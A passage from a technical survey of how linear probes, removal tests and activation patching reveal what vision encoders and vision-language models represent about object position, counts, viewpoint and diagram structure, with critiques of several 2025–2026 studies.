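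Reverse predictivity separates the two encoders much more clearly, and switching to the tuned penalty hardly changes it. Kutluozen and colleagues describe DINOv3 as partway between a random feature map and a linear world model. The 12 positions account for about a third of the variance they could explain in DINOv3, and almost none in the random encoder. The variance they predict is also concentrated in fewer main directions in DINOv3, where the top 17 principal components contain 90% of it, compared with the top 55 to 59 in random encoders.

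From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 encoders, probe accuracy rises from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse predictivity falls from 0.26 to 0.17. A low reverse predictivity therefore doesn't mean that DINOv3 locates objects only a third as well as it could. An encoder built for many tasks can reasonably use most of its variance for information other than object location.

Averaging the patch tokens instead of using the CLS token raises the probe's R² for the small animals from 0.87 to 0.91 but lowers it for the larger people from 0.89 to 0.77. The paper's explanation is that averaging preserves spatial information that the CLS token loses. This is consistent with the gain for animals but doesn't explain the drop for people. Pretraining also helps most for the animals. With the fixed penalty, the random encoder's CLS token reaches an R² of 0.41 for people but only 0.17 for animals.

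A comparison with raw pixels weakens the case that these scores come from pretraining. A linear probe on the images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, reaches an R² of 0.995, higher than DINOv3's. The pixels also reach 0.42 of their reverse-predictivity ceiling, compared with 0.31 for DINOv3. Each figure stays in its own lane, so the brightness of particular pixels probably reveals its position. A random encoder can therefore be too weak a baseline, because it may scramble information that was easy to use in the image.

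Transfer across styles is better evidence for DINOv3, though it doesn't hold for every encoder. CLIP's correlation in the other style is 0.34, close to the 0.31 of a random encoder of the same design. Even with DINOv3, the directions transfer better than the scale. The readout's predictions for the new style were useless as absolute positions until Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled them, and the rescaled predictions explained only 16% to 31% of the variance.

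The three tests can also favour a random encoder over a pretrained one. On dSprites, reverse predictivity is 0.61 for a random DINOv3 and 0.09 for the pretrained one, although a probe on the pretrained encoder is much more accurate (0.42 against 0.16). The random features vary in only about two main directions, and pictures of a shape on an empty background differ mostly in simple properties such as the shape's position and size.

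Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat high scores on their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen properties. A property also scores low if it follows a curved path through the features or occupies directions with little variance. Reverse predictivity depends on how one codes the properties. In two of six comparisons on dSprites and similar datasets, changing the coding changed which encoder scored higher, the pretrained or the random one. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained encoders reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and random ones 7% to 11%, so the results on SVG-World aren't limited to drawings.

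### Did the probe find the count or the area?

Every scene in SVG-World has six figures, so the dataset doesn't test counting. A probe for number can also rely on something else, because pictures with more objects usually have more of other things too, such as total object area. Suppose each training object covers 10 patches. A readout that divides the total object area by 10 then gets every count right. The table shows what happens when the total area stays at 60 patches however many objects there are.

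| Pictures | Objects | Patches per object | Total area | Area ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed object size | 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| | 4 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| | 6 | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| Fixed total area | 2 | 30 | 60 | 6 |
| | 4 | 15 | 60 | 6 |
| | 6 | 10 | 60 | 6 |

The readout now answers 6 for every picture. But a test that used only pictures with a fixed total area would allow another shortcut, because the objects would get smaller as their number increased. Spacing causes a similar problem, since density rises with number if the objects always share the same region, and the region grows with number if density is constant. A good test therefore requires the same readout to work on several sets of pictures that break different correlations.

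Researchers have developed several ways to separate number from other visual properties. In *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025), some sets of pictures hold total area constant and others hold total outline length constant. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) varies number, size and spacing independently, then uses a regression to estimate how much each affects the answers of people and networks.

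A study can include the right controls and still not apply them to its probe. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) made pictures with between 1 and 100 objects, including one set with a fixed total area and another with a fixed extent. They concluded from linear probes that number is available early in the vision encoders of several image-and-text models. But they trained those probes on a set in which every dot is the same size, so the coloured area increases with the number of dots. One dot covers 0.24% of the picture and 100 dots cover 24%, and each step up through the 12 numbers they used increases the coloured area by at least 25%. The probes could therefore have scored well by measuring area. Testing them on the fixed-area set would help to show whether they did.

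Retraining the readout on a new set of images also changes what the test shows. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) tested a frozen variational autoencoder on images in which object size varied from picture to picture. A linear readout of the number of objects was off by 1.8 to 2.7 on average, depending on object size. The researchers had retrained the readout on these images, so its accuracy shows that number can be recovered across sizes, but not that the original readout ignored size.

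Cho and colleagues controlled for dot size, total area and extent in three sets of pictures, each with 1 to 30 black and white dots. They also tested number against the proportion of dots that were white. In the hardest comparisons, the picture with the higher proportion of white dots had fewer white dots. A linear readout trained to pick the higher proportion was right 49.9% of the time on an AlexNet with random weights, no better than guessing, and 60.6% of the time on the pretrained one. Pretraining barely improved the comparison of numbers, but it made proportion easier to distinguish from number.

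Reporting only the scores on such conflicts can be misleading. An AlexNet trained on images of random noise reached 72.5% on the conflicts, well above the ImageNet-pretrained version. But it scored only 52.3% when the white-dot count and the proportion agreed, and its overall accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 75.2% for the ImageNet-pretrained version.

Cho and colleagues then compared the directions in which the features change with number and with proportion. Pretraining widened the angle between the two sets of directions in all 12 networks they tested. Artificially widening the angle in the pretrained features hardly changed how accurately a linear readout recovered either quantity, but removing the directions for one quantity then did less damage to the readout of the other. Two quantities can therefore be just as easy to decode when their directions are largely shared as when they are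 nearly separate. These edits test only the readout, so they don't show whether the network itself uses the same directions.

### Does the readout work outside its training range?

Test images usually come from the same range of conditions as the training images, which makes it hard to tell whether a successful probe has found a representation of the scene or only a few visual clues. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) tested this for viewing direction, the angle from which a camera sees a pair of objects.

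Each of the 48 rendered scenes contains a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moves, the renderer adjusts the camera's aim and zoom to keep the centres of the spheres at the same two pixels. The spheres' positions in the image therefore don't reveal the direction, but perspective, shading and shadows still do. Ding averaged the features in a small square at the centre of each sphere and trained a linear readout to predict the sine and cosine of the angle.

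The training cameras moved along six circles that passed through both objects. The test cameras moved along four ellipses around scenes not used to train the readout. Ding split the test views by their distance to the nearest training camera, measured in units of the gap between the spheres. Views closer than 0.25 counted as within coverage, and those at least 0.5 away counted as outside it. Ding also compared the encoders with a small nonlinear network that received only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows.

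The table gives the average error for five of the eight models; guessing would give 90°. PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 are image generators. Like reverse predictivity, the last column goes from the viewing direction to the features. It shows how much of the features' change along a camera path can be explained by the viewing direction, using the same two directions in feature space for every scene.

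| Source of the features | Error within coverage | Error outside coverage | Change explained by direction (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, large | 2.1° | 6.2° | 0.53 |
| PixArt-α | 4.5° | 6.5° | 0.71 |
| DINOv2, large | 2.6° | 6.8° | 0.69 |
| CLIP, large | 2.6° | 8.0° | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5° | 22.3° | 0.87 |
| Measured outlines and shadows | 2.4° | 63.4° | – |

Within coverage, a few simple measurements predict the viewing direction as well as the encoders do, so a low error there is no evidence that the encoders' features contain anything more than those measurements. Outside coverage, the measurements fail, but the error for seven of the eight encoders stays between 6° and 8°, so their features must contain something else that tracks the viewing direction.

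Stable Diffusion 3 extrapolates worst but has the highest R² in the last column. The two results come from different layers, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that a property can account for much of the variation in the features even when a readout of that property doesn't work in new conditions.

The result also depends on the objects. With cylinders in place of spheres, the error outside coverage rises to 68° for PixArt-α and 55° for DINOv2, while the error within coverage stays at or below 3° for both. This is probably because the visible top of a cylinder changes with the camera's height as well as its direction. Every view outside coverage also had a camera elevation that the readout hadn't been trained on near that viewing direction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new positions from that of new elevations.

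Scanned household objects were harder still. DINOv2's error on them was 10° within coverage and 48° outside it. Outside coverage, MAE had an error of 22°, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, had an error of 14°. The good results on spheres are therefore only limited evidence about how these models encode viewpoint in ordinary photographs.

Ding notes that only the readout has to extrapolate, because the encoders may well have seen similar viewpoints in pretraining. The main comparisons are with image measurements and each model's input, not with an encoder that has random weights. So the experiment makes a simple visual shortcut unlikely for spheres, but it doesn't measure how much of the extrapolation comes from pretraining.

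The same design would work for counting. One could train a readout on pictures of one to five medium-sized objects and test it on pictures of much smaller or larger objects. Testing it on eight objects would require a readout that predicts a number, because a classifier can't output a class that wasn't in its training data.

### When a linear probe misses a linear code

Probes can also fail on properties that the features represent linearly. This can happen under superposition, where an encoder has more properties to represent than features, so several properties share directions.

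Suppose a model represents a patch with two features, which are (1, 0) if the patch is red, (0, 1) if it is green and (½, ½) if it is blue. This is a linear representation, since the features are a sum of fixed vectors, one per colour, each multiplied by 1 if the colour is present and 0 if not. But a linear probe can't answer the yes-or-no question "is it blue?" The vector for blue is halfway between the other two, so the probe's score for blue is always the average of its scores for red and green. If those are both negative, the score for blue is too. A nonlinear readout can detect blue by checking whether both features are above zero.

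This readout works only because the patch has one colour at a time. If red and green were both present at half strength, they would produce the same vector as blue. Recovering superposed properties therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few are present at once.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compare how many features linear and nonlinear methods need. With d possible properties, of which at most k are present at once, the requirements are roughly

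nonlinear: k ln(d/k)

linear: (k²/ln k) ln(d/k)

To represent a million properties with 100 present at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 features and a linear one about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one. With only 10 properties present at once, the nonlinear method needs about 115 features and the linear one about 500, so the 768 features of a ViT-B/16 would be enough for both. These figures ignore constant factors, but they suggest that superposition is a more serious problem for probes on crowded scenes than on simple ones.

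New combinations of properties make the problem worse. If the training data show property A with B, and B with C, but never A with C, a probe for A can rely partly on features that belong to B and may fail on a test image with A and C. In simulations with this kind of gap, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes with sparse coding, which searches for the smallest set of properties that could have produced each feature vector. When sparse coding was given the true vector for every property, a classifier trained on its output was about 97% accurate on new combinations. When it learned the vectors from data, accuracy was 92% with up to 500 properties, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of properties, sparse coding no longer learned the vectors well and was less accurate than the probe.

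The evidence from real networks is much weaker. On eight text-classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and a linear probe 95.6%. Those tests didn't hold out any combinations of properties, so they couldn't reveal the failure seen in the simulations.

Superposition might explain some of the poor counting scores of linear probes. Wu and colleagues replaced a linear readout with an MLP on the same frozen features, and accuracy on Clevr-Count rose by 29 points. This would happen if the features represented the count linearly but in directions shared with other properties. It would also happen if they represented the count nonlinearly, and the two accuracies aren't enough to tell which is the case.

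## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can read a count from an encoder's features even if the count has no effect on anything the model does. To test whether a model uses such information, researchers change the features while the model is running and check whether its answer changes. Li and colleagues did this by shuffling the same-object signal among DINOv2's patch tokens.

### Removing a property from the features

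An early systematic test by removal comes from language models. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked whether BERT uses properties such as parts of speech when it predicts words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's vectors and then removed the directions that the classifier relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, removal replaces each vector h with

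h′ = h − (w · h) w

Suppose a classifier's direction is w = (0.6, 0.8) and a word's vector is h = (2, 1). Then w · h = 2, and removing that direction from h leaves h′ = h − 2w = (0.8, −0.6). The new score, w · h′, is 0 for every word, so this classifier can no longer tell words apart. The researchers trained another classifier on the altered vectors, removed its directions too, and continued until a new classifier did hardly better than always giving the most common label. Then they passed the final vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

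Removing any set of directions may do damage, so a control removed the same number of directions at random. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. The score is this high because the input included the word being predicted.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
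| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but unused. A probe can detect them well above chance, yet word prediction is no worse without them. Removing part-of-speech information lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by fewer than 5. The result for dependencies is hard to interpret because removing them takes out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing 738 at random is almost as destructive. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for word prediction (0.085), although six properties are too few to rule out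 a moderate one.

The test covers only the last step of the model, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. The result also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it can also remove information correlated with the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the method with two newer, more precise ones. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average vectors of the classes, and LEACE makes the smallest change that defeats a linear classifier. In two of three tests, random removal did more damage than the original method, which would count as no evidence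 that the model uses the property. Random removal did not do more damage than either of the newer methods.

### Patching a vision transformer that counts

Activation patching is another way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers run the model on two pictures, copy the vectors of some tokens from one run into the other, and check whether the answer moves towards the model's original answer for the picture that supplied the vectors.

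Huang and Chang (2025, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*) tested this on a pretrained ViT-B/32 that they had fine-tuned to count one to ten black shapes. They ran the model on two pictures, one with two shapes and the other with only one of those shapes, in the same place. In the middle layers, copying the shared shape's token from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2. The token must have carried some information about the rest of the picture, yet a linear probe on such tokens recovered the count poorly. In the last layers, the probe on these tokens exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer changed the answer.

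The late result is partly due to the architecture. The model takes its answer from the CLS token, so the patch tokens can't affect it after the final attention step. The middle-layer result is more informative because it shows that a model can depend on a count that a linear probe decodes poorly. With three or four shapes, copying tokens moved the answer in the right direction but often not all the way, so each token probably carried only partial information. The experiment doesn't show whether the encoder used counts before fine-tuning.

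### Counting stones on a Go board

Because a pretrained encoder doesn't output counts by itself, researchers can compare the probe's counts with those from a vision-language model, which joins an encoder to a language model.

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a small model of this kind to find out where counting fails. The model has to count the black stones in pictures of 19-by-19 Go boards. The number of white stones differs from the number of black ones by up to 30, so the total area of the stones is a poor guide to the count. Each stone is the size of one patch, so every point on the board has its own token.

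The toy model has a two-layer vision encoder and a two-layer language model. Pang and colleagues first trained the language model to count up to 99 occurrences of a given letter in a string of text. They then trained the whole model to count up to 49 stones while continuing the text task. So the model learned to answer "75" when counting letters, but never when counting stones.

Next, they trained a linear probe on the encoder's output, again using only boards with up to 49 black stones. The probe f takes a single token and gives 1 if there is a black stone at that point and 0 if not. With tokens z₁ to z₃₆₁, the estimated count is

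N = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

| Number to count | Letters in text | Stones, model's answer | Stones, error of the summed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 100% correct | 100% correct | practically 0 |
| 50–99 | 100% correct | about 0% correct | practically 0 |
| 100–120 | fails | about 0% correct | practically 0 |

To test whether the model uses these tokens, the researchers masked the tokens of k black stones so that the attention steps ignored them. If the model uses them, its answer should fall by exactly k. The answer fell by k almost every time for one to three stones and slightly less often for four. For five stones, the paper gives two different figures, 73% and 77%.

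### Detecting stones is not storing a total

The probe makes 361 separate yes-or-no predictions, and the researchers add them up to get the total. This sum would be just as accurate if each token recorded only what was at its own point and nothing in the model counted the stones. The near-zero error up to 120 stones therefore shows that the encoder represents the stones separately, even on crowded boards, but not that any part of the model stores a total such as 75.

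Extending the sum from 49 to 120 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the question about any one point is the same on a full board as on a sparse one. The raw pixels of a patch would probably be enough to answer it. The design also removes the hardest part of counting, which is working out where each object ends.

The masking test is good evidence that the model's answers depend on the stones' tokens. But masking removes a whole token, not just the direction the probe found, so its effect is much like erasing a stone from the picture. Pang and colleagues ran the test only on boards with up to 49 stones, where the model already counts correctly, so it can't show what happens to the stones on a board with 75.

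Pang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the model retains the quantity throughout and fails only at the last step, when it has to express it in words or digits. They call this the "fractured magnitude hypothesis", meaning that the model has separate, unconnected representations of number for pictures and for text.

The paper's best evidence is a comparison task. The model has to say whether a board has as many black stones as a string has copies of a letter. It was trained with up to 49 stones. For 50 to 99 stones, where it can't name the number, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model itself has to combine the stones in this task, so it must have some sense of quantity beyond 49. However, a rough estimate could produce this accuracy, and the model did no better than guessing above 100.

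The researchers also probed both layers of the language model and report 100% accuracy, which they take to mean that the exact number is present just before the output. But they trained these probes on boards with up to 49 stones and tested them on boards with 50 to 99. A probe trained to classify totals couldn't have given an answer above 49, so these are most likely the same stone detectors, whose outputs the researchers again added up.

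Another piece of evidence is that the toy language model mostly uses different attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, to count stones and to count letters. In 74% of cases, the smallest sets of heads that preserved its answers didn't overlap. But the model has only four heads, so two small sets can easily have none in common.

The failure may have a simpler explanation in how the model writes numbers. It produces one digit at a time, and in training no two-digit answer about stones began with 5 or higher. For quantities above 49, its errors are mostly answers of 49, small numbers such as 5 and 6, or missing answers. Some of those fives and sixes may be the first digit of a number in the fifties or sixties, after which the model stopped. This would still be a failure to express the quantity, but it wouldn't require two unconnected number systems.

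Pang and colleagues repeated the main analysis on Qwen3-VL-32B, a large pretrained model, with 6-by-6 boards. The model's accuracy fell sharply above 5 stones and was close to zero by 15. The summed probe on its vision encoder was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, and probe accuracy stayed above 99% through the first 40 layers of the language model. The same objection applies to the sum, and they ran the masking test only on the toy model.

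Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, raise the related objection to earlier counting studies that a linear probe can reach over 99% accuracy on simple synthetic pictures before the model has processed the image at all. They instead used patching on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with pairs of pictures that had different numbers of dots but otherwise the same layout. In the language model's first 15 layers, copying all the image tokens from one run to the other changed the answer. After that, the image tokens quickly lost their influence, and by layer 23 copying only the last token of the prompt was most effective.

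This is better evidence of a stored total than the Go-board sum, because a single token's vector is enough to change the answer. The total appears well into the language model, not at the encoder's output. The pictures had at most ten dots, so the result doesn't extend to 75 stones. *Getting to the Point* (2026) found the same two stages in versions of Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned to count, although the layer at which the image tokens stopped mattering varied.

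### Where seven models lose the count

In NumerosityVLM, Fu and colleagues also place the main problem in the language model, but they used a different probe. They averaged the tokens at each layer and trained a linear classifier to predict the total number of objects from the average, so they did no adding themselves. Their benchmark has 10,800 pictures of apples, butterflies and human figures, with 12 totals from 1 to 100. Its six versions control object size and spacing or remove texture, shape and colour.

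Four of the seven models averaged 77.6% and the other three averaged 21.1%, while guessing would give 8.3%. The stronger group scored 95% on totals up to 4 but only 52% on those between 20 and 100. In both groups, number could be decoded with the probe from early in the vision encoder to its end. The groups diverged in the later layers of the language model, where the probe's accuracy fell rapidly for the weaker models.

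The probes may have measured coloured area instead of number, so the claim about the encoders is less certain than the one about the models' answers. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their probing is correlational, since they didn't change any features to see what would happen.

The best support for the paper's conclusion comes from comparing two models of the same family, InternVL3-1B and InternVL3-8B. They have the same type of vision encoder and the same input size, but their language models have about 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model scored 15.6% and the larger one 77.2%. This comparison doesn't depend on the probes, but training may also have left the two encoders with different weights.

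The stronger models' language components also represented written numbers in a more orderly way. Fu and colleagues gave each component the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100 and found the main direction in which its vectors varied. Position along that direction had an average rank correlation with n of 0.92 in the stronger group and 0.64 in the weaker one. The study covered only seven models, so this difference could easily reflect the general quality of the language models.

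### Positions and distances on a chart

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked three models 3,968 questions about one set of simple scatter plots with up to 16 points. The questions covered the number of points, their positions, the distance between two of them, the highest or lowest point and the average position. All three models' counting accuracy fell from 100% with one point to 0% with 16.

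Linear probes on the vision encoders predicted the coordinates of each point with 100% accuracy in all three models, but probes on the language models' layers did worse. Tartaglini and colleagues probed distance only in LLaMA-3.2, where the probes were again 100% accurate in the vision encoder but largely failed in the language model. They conclude that much of the problem arises when information passes from the encoder to the language model.

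The distance result is the more surprising of the two. If two points can each have a horizontal position of 1 or 2, they are 0 apart when the positions match and 1 apart when they differ. This is the XOR problem, which a linear readout of two separate position codes can't solve, so the encoder would have to combine the two points itself. But in about half of the benchmark's two-point plots, one point is always at (1, 1), so the distance depends only on the other point. If the probe's training plots had the same design, knowing positions would solve much of the task.

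These probes also read far more input than a standard linear probe. For LLaMA-3.2, each probe read the vectors of all 1,601 image tokens joined end to end, about 2 million numbers per picture, while the position probes had only 1,200 training pictures. A random-encoder baseline would show how much of the 100% is due to pretraining. The probes on the language models read only the question tokens, so their lower scores don't prove that the information was missing from the language models' image tokens.

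Other tests support the idea that the models fail to extract positions. When Tartaglini and colleagues put the correct coordinates in the prompt, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved on most tasks. The performance of InternVL3, which was already good at listing coordinates, changed little.

LLaMA-3.2 was an exception on the distance task, where its scores didn't improve with the correct coordinates. In its written reasoning, the model lists the coordinates of both points and then applies the distance formula, so it probably makes mistakes in the arithmetic. It also appears not to use the distance that the probe finds in its encoder, since it calculates the distance from the coordinates instead.

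Full fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples helped in most cases but not all.

| Accuracy (%), before / after fine-tuning | Count | Position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 | 63.5 / 99.3 | 63.9 / 91.7 | 56.6 / 87.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 65.8 / 86.8 | 41.9 / 88.0 | 33.8 / 36.3 |
| InternVL3 | 63.9 / 100.0 | 91.5 / 99.2 | 69.7 / 87.7 |

Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors reflect limits of the architecture, but overfitting is at least as likely, because the models reached 98% to 99% on their training examples. Not all vision-language models fail at these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.5% on counting and 100% on distance without fine-tuning. The researchers trained every part of each model at once, so the gains don't show whether the encoder or the language model had to change.

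### Can fine-tuning make an existing signal usable?

An experiment on diagrams separates the two by keeping the encoder frozen. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) drew diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about 11 properties. It did well on simple ones, scoring 95.5% on the colour of a node and 83.8% on the number of arrows. It scored 53.9% on the direction of an arrow between two nodes, barely better than guessing.

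Yoshida and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens throughout the model. At first, some probes scored 100% by decoding the colour of whatever was in the patch, without identifying the right node. Adding training pictures in which the node was missing fixed this. The probes could then decode number from almost every patch, including the empty background. They could hardly decode arrow direction in the vision encoder, but they could decode it in the language model at the words that name the two nodes. Yoshida and colleagues counted any accuracy above chance as a success, which is a low bar.

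To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, the researchers replaced the tokens on which the probe did best with an average vector, then compared the loss of accuracy with that from replacing the same number of random tokens. For counting arrows, they replaced the half of the image tokens on which the probe did best. In the last vision layer they tested, this reduced the model's accuracy to 50.4%, compared with 72.1% when they replaced random tokens. The model's count therefore depends on the tokens where the probe does best, although replacing a token also removes any other information it contains. The test was uninformative for arrow direction because the model's accuracy was already close to chance and could hardly fall further.

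They then fine-tuned the model on 4,900 diagrams with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to some of them. They fine-tuned only the language model in one run and also the vision encoder in another.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | Language model tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of an arrow | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Two-step path between nodes | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 |
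| Number of arrows at a node (incoming) | 53.7 | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| Total number of arrows | 83.8 | 88.3 | 87.8 |

Tuning only the language model raised accuracy on arrow direction by 17 points. The encoder's output did not change, so it must already have contained enough information for that improvement. Probe scores in the language model stayed nearly the same. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to use signals it already had, since new information should have made the probes more accurate.

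If this is right, a large gain from fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean that the pretrained model lacked the information. But for two-step paths, most of the improvement came only when the encoder changed too, so the encoder probably had to learn to represent something it had not represented well before.

Yoshida and colleagues offer other explanations for the unchanged probe scores. Fine-tuning may have altered nonlinear processing or the last steps before the answer, which linear probes on the features wouldn't detect. LoRA added only rank-4 updates to the weights, which may have been too limited to reorganise the features as a whole. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so it may change features that LoRA left unchanged. The language model may also have learned a new way to calculate arrow direction from the frozen patch tokens, as a larger readout can. In that case the information was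 already present, but the tuned model did not necessarily use the signal the probe found.

Gao and colleagues got the opposite result with hidden words and distorted characters, which their model could read only after they tuned the encoder. Comparing these two kinds of tuning on Clevr-Count and Clevr-Dist would help show whether counts and distances are more like arrow directions or hidden words.
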